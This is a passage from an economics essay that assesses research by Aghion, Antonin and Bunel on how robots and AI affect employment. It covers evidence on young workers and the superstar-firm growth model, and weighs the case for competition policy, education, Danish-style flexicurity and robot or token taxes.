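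As with robots, employment can grow at firms that adopt AI without growing in the surrounding area. The US studies that Aghion and his coauthors list in their slides find more employment at firms that use AI, but one finds a local effect close to zero and another finds a negative one.

Business stealing from foreign firms is also less likely to protect jobs in many of the services where AI is most useful. At the hearing, the deputy Olivier Fayssat gave the example of a notary's office that goes from ten clerks to one but will not have ten times as many deeds to process. Bunel replied that gains in market share work differently across sectors. He had also warned that French firms that adopt AI late will lose out to competitors that already use it.

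### Generative AI and junior jobs

The adoption data in the 2025 study end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Newer evidence suggests that generative AI may be reducing demand for young workers in particular. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

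INSEE's *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) finds that employment in the activities most exposed to AI, especially computer programming, has been falling for two years in both France and the United States. Output in these activities has been rising, as one would expect if AI were doing part of the work. In both countries, the decline in employment appears to affect mainly young people entering the sector. Many of them are probably graduates, the group that robots seemed to harm least.

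Other explanations are possible. INSEE also notes that US investment in computing equipment and software grew strongly during the pandemic, then stalled in 2023 and 2024, when interest rates were high. Such a slowdown would also affect new hires first, although it would not by itself explain why output kept rising.

Axelle Arquié, an economist at the French research center CEPII, told the April 2026 hearing that the data on young workers were still emerging and contested. In her view, firms that are unsure about a new technology begin by hiring fewer people, so young workers are affected first. If AI agents become as capable as their developers promise, more senior jobs could be affected too.

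The French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor, 2026) wrote in June 2026 that AI's effect on total employment "remains relatively small for now". A small total effect is compatible with a sharp fall in hiring for junior programming jobs, because those jobs are only a small part of the French labor market.

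## Does policy decide whether the gains arrive and who gets them?

French firms that automated hired more people, while some of their competitors lost business. Whether a whole country gains therefore depends partly on things governments can influence, such as how easily new firms can challenge large ones and how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel name competition, education and labor market policy as the three policy areas that matter. They offer a full theory for competition, an inference from their regressions for education, and very little support for labor market policy.

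### The superstar-firm model

The argument about competition comes from a separate model in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2023). The model is meant to explain why US productivity growth rose and then fell while large firms gained market share. In manufacturing, trade and services, productivity grew by 0.79% a year from 1988 to 1995, 2.11% from 1996 to 2005, and 0.37% from 2006 to 2019.

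In the model, any firm can improve the quality of a product through research, and the firm with the best version takes over the market. A few superstar firms are also permanently more efficient at production and distribution, because rivals cannot easily copy logistics like Amazon's or Walmart's.

The winner sets its price just low enough to keep out the firm it has displaced, so its profit depends on how efficient that firm is. In the working paper version, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022) choose values that match US data. Each innovation improves quality by about 25%, and superstar firms are about 18% more efficient than ordinary ones. These values imply the following profits before research and overhead costs.

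| Seller | Firm it displaced | Price relative to cost | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | Ordinary | 1.47 | 32% |
| Superstar | Superstar | 1.25 | 20% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1.25 | 20% |
| Ordinary | Superstar | 1.05 | 5% |

Overhead costs stop superstars from taking over every market. These costs rise with the square of the number of products a firm sells, so a firm that doubles its range pays four times as much to manage it. If information technology made it cheaper to monitor many activities at once, every firm would like to expand, but superstars would do so at the expense of the others because they earn more from each additional product. A 19% fall in overhead costs raises superstars' share of sales from 46% to 58%, which matches the rise in US concentration between 1987 and 2012.

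Growth speeds up at first because superstars do more research to enter new markets, and their efficient methods spread to more products. But an innovator is now more likely to face a superstar. Given the profits in the table, an ordinary firm that improves a randomly chosen product could expect to keep 13% of sales as profit before the expansion and 11% after. Superstars also meet each other more often, so their expected profit falls from about 26.5% to 25%. Both kinds of firm end up doing less research. In the simulation, growth stays above its old rate for about five years and eventually settles below it.

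### How well the model fits

Cheaper overhead explains only part of the changes in US growth. Aghion and colleagues calculate that it accounts for 0.25 of the 0.42 percentage points by which growth was lower after 2005 than before 1996. They attribute the rest to research becoming more expensive. Cheaper overhead also accounts for 0.31 points of the 1.31-point rise in growth in the middle period, and for 0.56 points of the 1.74-point fall that followed.

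They choose overhead and research costs to make the model match the observed concentration and long-run growth, so that match is not evidence for the model. The temporary burst is a better test because they did not fit the model to it, and the model explains about a quarter of it.

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel also credit the model with explaining markups, the ratio of prices to costs. The average US markup had risen, mostly because firms with high markups had grown, while markups within firms showed no clear upward trend. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues also described a rising average markup in their first version (2019). But in the 2022 calibration, the growth of high-markup firms almost exactly offsets falling markups within firms, and the average stays at 1.24. The labor share also barely changes in the simulation, although it fell by about 6% in these industries between 1987 and 2012.

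Firm owners still gain. Rents, the share of output left after wages, research and overhead, rise from 10.8% to 12.5% when both overhead and research costs change. The model therefore gives some reason to think that a technology can enrich established firms while slowing growth.

Other economists explain the same trends differently. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates blame slower imitation of leading firms, Michael Peters and Conor Walsh blame slower population growth, and Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi blame falling interest rates. Aghion and colleagues regard these accounts as complementary to their own, and several causes could have operated together. But the accounts have different implications for policy. For example, competition authorities might make imitation easier, but they can do nothing about population growth.

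### Merger rules, data and AI suppliers

In the reworked version for BBVA OpenMind, the authors blame a lack of merger rules and data sharing. The United States and the European Union both review mergers, so the complaint about merger rules makes more sense if it means that the rules are weak rather than missing.

Neither proposal follows directly from the model. The model has a fixed number of firms, which grow only by innovating and never buy each other, so it cannot show whether blocking mergers or protecting startups would raise growth. Data sharing is closer to what the model covers. It could help ordinary firms catch up with the superstars' efficiency, and in the model a smaller efficiency gap always raises long-run growth.

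The value of such a policy depends on why superstars expanded. If their overhead became cheaper, the early burst of growth and the later slowdown together are equivalent to a permanent loss of only 0.12% of consumption. Consumption stays above its old path for about 25 years, so a government that stopped the expansion would give up those gains. If superstars instead became 4% more efficient relative to their rivals, the equivalent loss is 3.28%. Unless research also became cheaper, that version predicts a long-run decline in growth of 0.63 percentage points, larger than the actual decline of 0.42.

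Evidence from US industries is consistent with a trade-off over time. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who found that rising concentration went along with faster productivity growth in the 1990s but slower growth in the 2000s. This is a correlation, and testing competition policy would require comparing industries or countries before and after a change in the rules.

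Aghion has since applied the argument to AI. Zhao (2026) reports his September 2026 speech to the Shanghai conference in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：学校应保留部分“不用AI”的学习*, an article for China Science Daily. Aghion said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and that the market for graphics chips is also highly concentrated. He described a conflict at the center of creative destruction, in which innovators need large rewards but, once they succeed, can use their position to keep out the next innovator.

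Cloud and chip companies sell inputs that almost every AI developer needs. They could slow innovation by charging high prices, even if they never entered their customers' markets, or by favoring their own AI products. This danger is somewhat different from the one in the model, where superstar firms compete with other firms to sell the same products.

Aghion's recent proposals also go beyond restraining large firms. He and Margrethe Vestager, who used to run EU competition policy, belong to a group that wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). If world capacity doubled by then, Europe would need six times what it has now. In November 2026, Aghion urged the EU to encourage new AI companies and relax its limits on state aid (Euronews, 2026, *Europe must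 embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says*). The EU has those limits partly to stop governments from favoring particular firms over their competitors. Relaxing them would help competition only if the money went to challengers, and large established companies are often better at obtaining it.

### Would more education have saved jobs?

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel call for more schooling and continuous training because job losses are larger among the least educated. This pattern also appears outside France. Their 2022 survey with Jaravel cites a study of 17 developed countries by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found no effect of robots on total employment but a decline in low-skilled workers' share of it.

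These results show who lost jobs, but they don't show that the same people would have kept them with more schooling. Suppose robots replace 20 of the 100 workers on an assembly line. If all 100 had high school diplomas, the robots would still replace 20 of them, because the number depends on what the machines can do. A diploma would help those 20 only if it made other work easier to find or had kept them off the assembly line in the first place. And if many more people had diplomas, each would face more competition for the jobs that require one.

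The French regressions could have come closer to testing this by examining whether an additional robot did less damage in a better educated area. Instead, they control for the education of each zone's population, which accounts only for any general tendency of better educated areas to do better. Even a comparison of robots' effects across areas would be open to doubt, because educated areas differ in many other ways. A more convincing study would use a school reform or training program that reached some workers and not others for reasons unrelated to robots.

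The later research on firms weakens the case further. Unskilled industrial workers also gained jobs at French firms that invested in machines, which would be surprising if lack of schooling made people unable to work alongside new technology. The early plant-level results in the BBVA OpenMind version also showed a positive effect for low-skilled employees, though it was less statistically significant than for middle- and high-skilled ones. Unskilled workers may still have lost jobs at competing firms, so the results do not rule out a benefit from training.

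Aghion's advice on education had become more specific by 2026. In Shanghai, he said that schools should keep part of their teaching free of AI, so that students learn to read, calculate and think for themselves, and should vet the AI tools students use. Zhao reports him saying that otherwise an entire generation might be unable to do sums or concentrate on reading. He also said that people need to value manual work and social skills more than ever, which fits the evidence that language models overlap most with office work. The 2019 article, by contrast, looks only at levels of formal education. According to Chen, he thinks schools should above all teach people how to learn, so that they can adapt as jobs change.

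### Moving workers to growing firms

The authors explain their case for labor market policy better in the BBVA OpenMind version than in the 2019 article. They argue that because plants that automate go on to hire more people, any fall in employment in the surrounding area must be due mainly to labor market frictions, the obstacles that keep workers from moving to growing firms.

Their choice of outcome, the employment-to-population ratio, provides some support for this. Suppose a zone has 1,000 people, 640 of them employed, and robots eliminate 10 jobs. If the 10 workers find other jobs nearby, the ratio stays at 64%. If they move away, both employment and population fall, and the ratio drops only to 63.6%. If they stay and do not work, it drops to 63%. A large and lasting fall in the ratio therefore suggests that many people neither found new work nor left.

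However, growing firms may not have enough openings for everyone. In the earlier example, the factory that automated added 10 workers while its competitor cut 15, so five people would have to find work elsewhere even if moving were effortless. Frictions also have many causes. A worker may lack the right skills, be unable to afford housing near the new job, or face an employer reluctant to hire because dismissal is expensive. Each would call for a different policy, and the authors do not estimate how much any of them matters.

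Aghion now recommends Danish flexicurity, in which employers can hire and fire easily while the state pays generous unemployment benefits and helps people retrain. In theory this suits an economy with a lot of business stealing, because it lets successful firms grow and protects the income of people whose employers shrink. In Shanghai, Aghion cited the Danish system as a way to help workers move between jobs. The Czech weekly Respekt put the same advice in the headline of a June 2026 interview, *Nebát se inovací a starat se o lidi jako Dánové* ("Don't fear innovation and look after people as the Danes do").

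The robot studies allow a rough comparison between countries but don't test the Danish system. The estimated job loss per robot is larger in France than in the United States, while in Germany robots reduced manufacturing employment but not total employment. Dismissing workers is much easier in the United States than in Germany, so if flexible rules were enough to protect employment, one would expect the United States to have done better than Germany. The United States lacks Denmark's benefits and retraining, however, so this result doesn't count against flexicurity. Germany also exports far more cars than France and makes many of its own robots, which could explain its better result even if labor market policy made no difference.

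Flexicurity is also expensive. *Automation and Taxation* (2021), a paper on how automation affects government revenue, notes that most research on taxing automation assumes governments can afford essential services. If automation reduces wages' share of income, a country that relies on payroll taxes could find it harder to pay for benefits and retraining just as more people need them.

### Taxing robots

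A robot tax would slow automation instead of helping workers adjust to it. In their 2022 survey with Jaravel, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel argue that a country that introduced one alone could lose jobs. Suppose a French and a German factory each employ 100 people and sell to the same customers. If both automate, neither takes business from the other, and each might end up with 95 workers. If a tax stops only the French factory from automating, the German one can undercut it and might grow to 110 workers while the French one shrinks to 85. France would then have 10 fewer jobs than it would have had without the tax.

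The argument is strongest for traded goods. A French hospital or notary's office faces few foreign competitors, so taxing its machines would send little work abroad. The argument also depends on which estimates one believes. The positive results for French firms concern industrial equipment in general, while the authors' own regional estimates for robots are negative but fragile. If the main European economies introduced the same tax together, French firms would lose less business to their neighbors but would still have competitors elsewhere.

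Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2018) reach a conclusion more favorable to taxing robots because they look for the tax that best balances efficiency against inequality, regardless of its effect on the number of jobs. As Aghion and colleagues summarize their paper, taxing the people who invent new technology is a mistake because it would discourage innovation, but a modest tax on using robots may be the best policy if robots increase inequality. The right rate depends on how strongly robots affect wages and employment, and the French studies disagree about those effects.

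Another argument for such a tax is that existing taxes favor machines. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 euros in wages and 30 in payroll taxes, while a machine that does the same work costs 110 euros and 5 in tax. The firm saves 15 euros by buying the machine, even though it uses more resources than the worker. *Automation and Taxation* describes a 2020 study in which Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo find that the US tax system is biased toward capital in this way. The bias reduces the labor share most needlessly in jobs where machines are barely better than people, and they calculate that a tax reform could raise the share again. Governments could remove the bias by cutting payroll taxes instead of taxing robots.

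AI software is harder to count than robots, which makes taxing it harder in practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI's economic risks, proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It rates this tax as easy to audit and unlikely to harm innovation, but rates a tax triggered by automation-related layoffs as hard to audit. The objection about foreign competition would still apply to a national token tax wherever companies use AI to produce exports.

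### Steering the technology

Acemoglu thinks policy should also influence which technologies people develop. In his model with Restrepo, new tasks for workers can offset automation, but private companies won't necessarily choose the right balance between the two, particularly if the tax system rewards replacing people. He therefore wants governments to use taxes, research funding and regulation to favor AI that makes workers more capable or gives them new things to do.

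Aghion, Antonin and Bunel come close to this question at the end of their article, where they propose studying whether labor market conditions lead innovators toward automation or new products. But in their policy advice, they take the direction of technology as given and focus on keeping markets open and preparing workers.

Steering would require officials to recognize in advance which technologies replace workers and which complement them, and this can be hard. In France, for example, even unskilled employment rose at firms that bought industrial machinery, so a government that had discouraged such purchases to protect unskilled workers might have harmed them, at least in industries with strong foreign competition.
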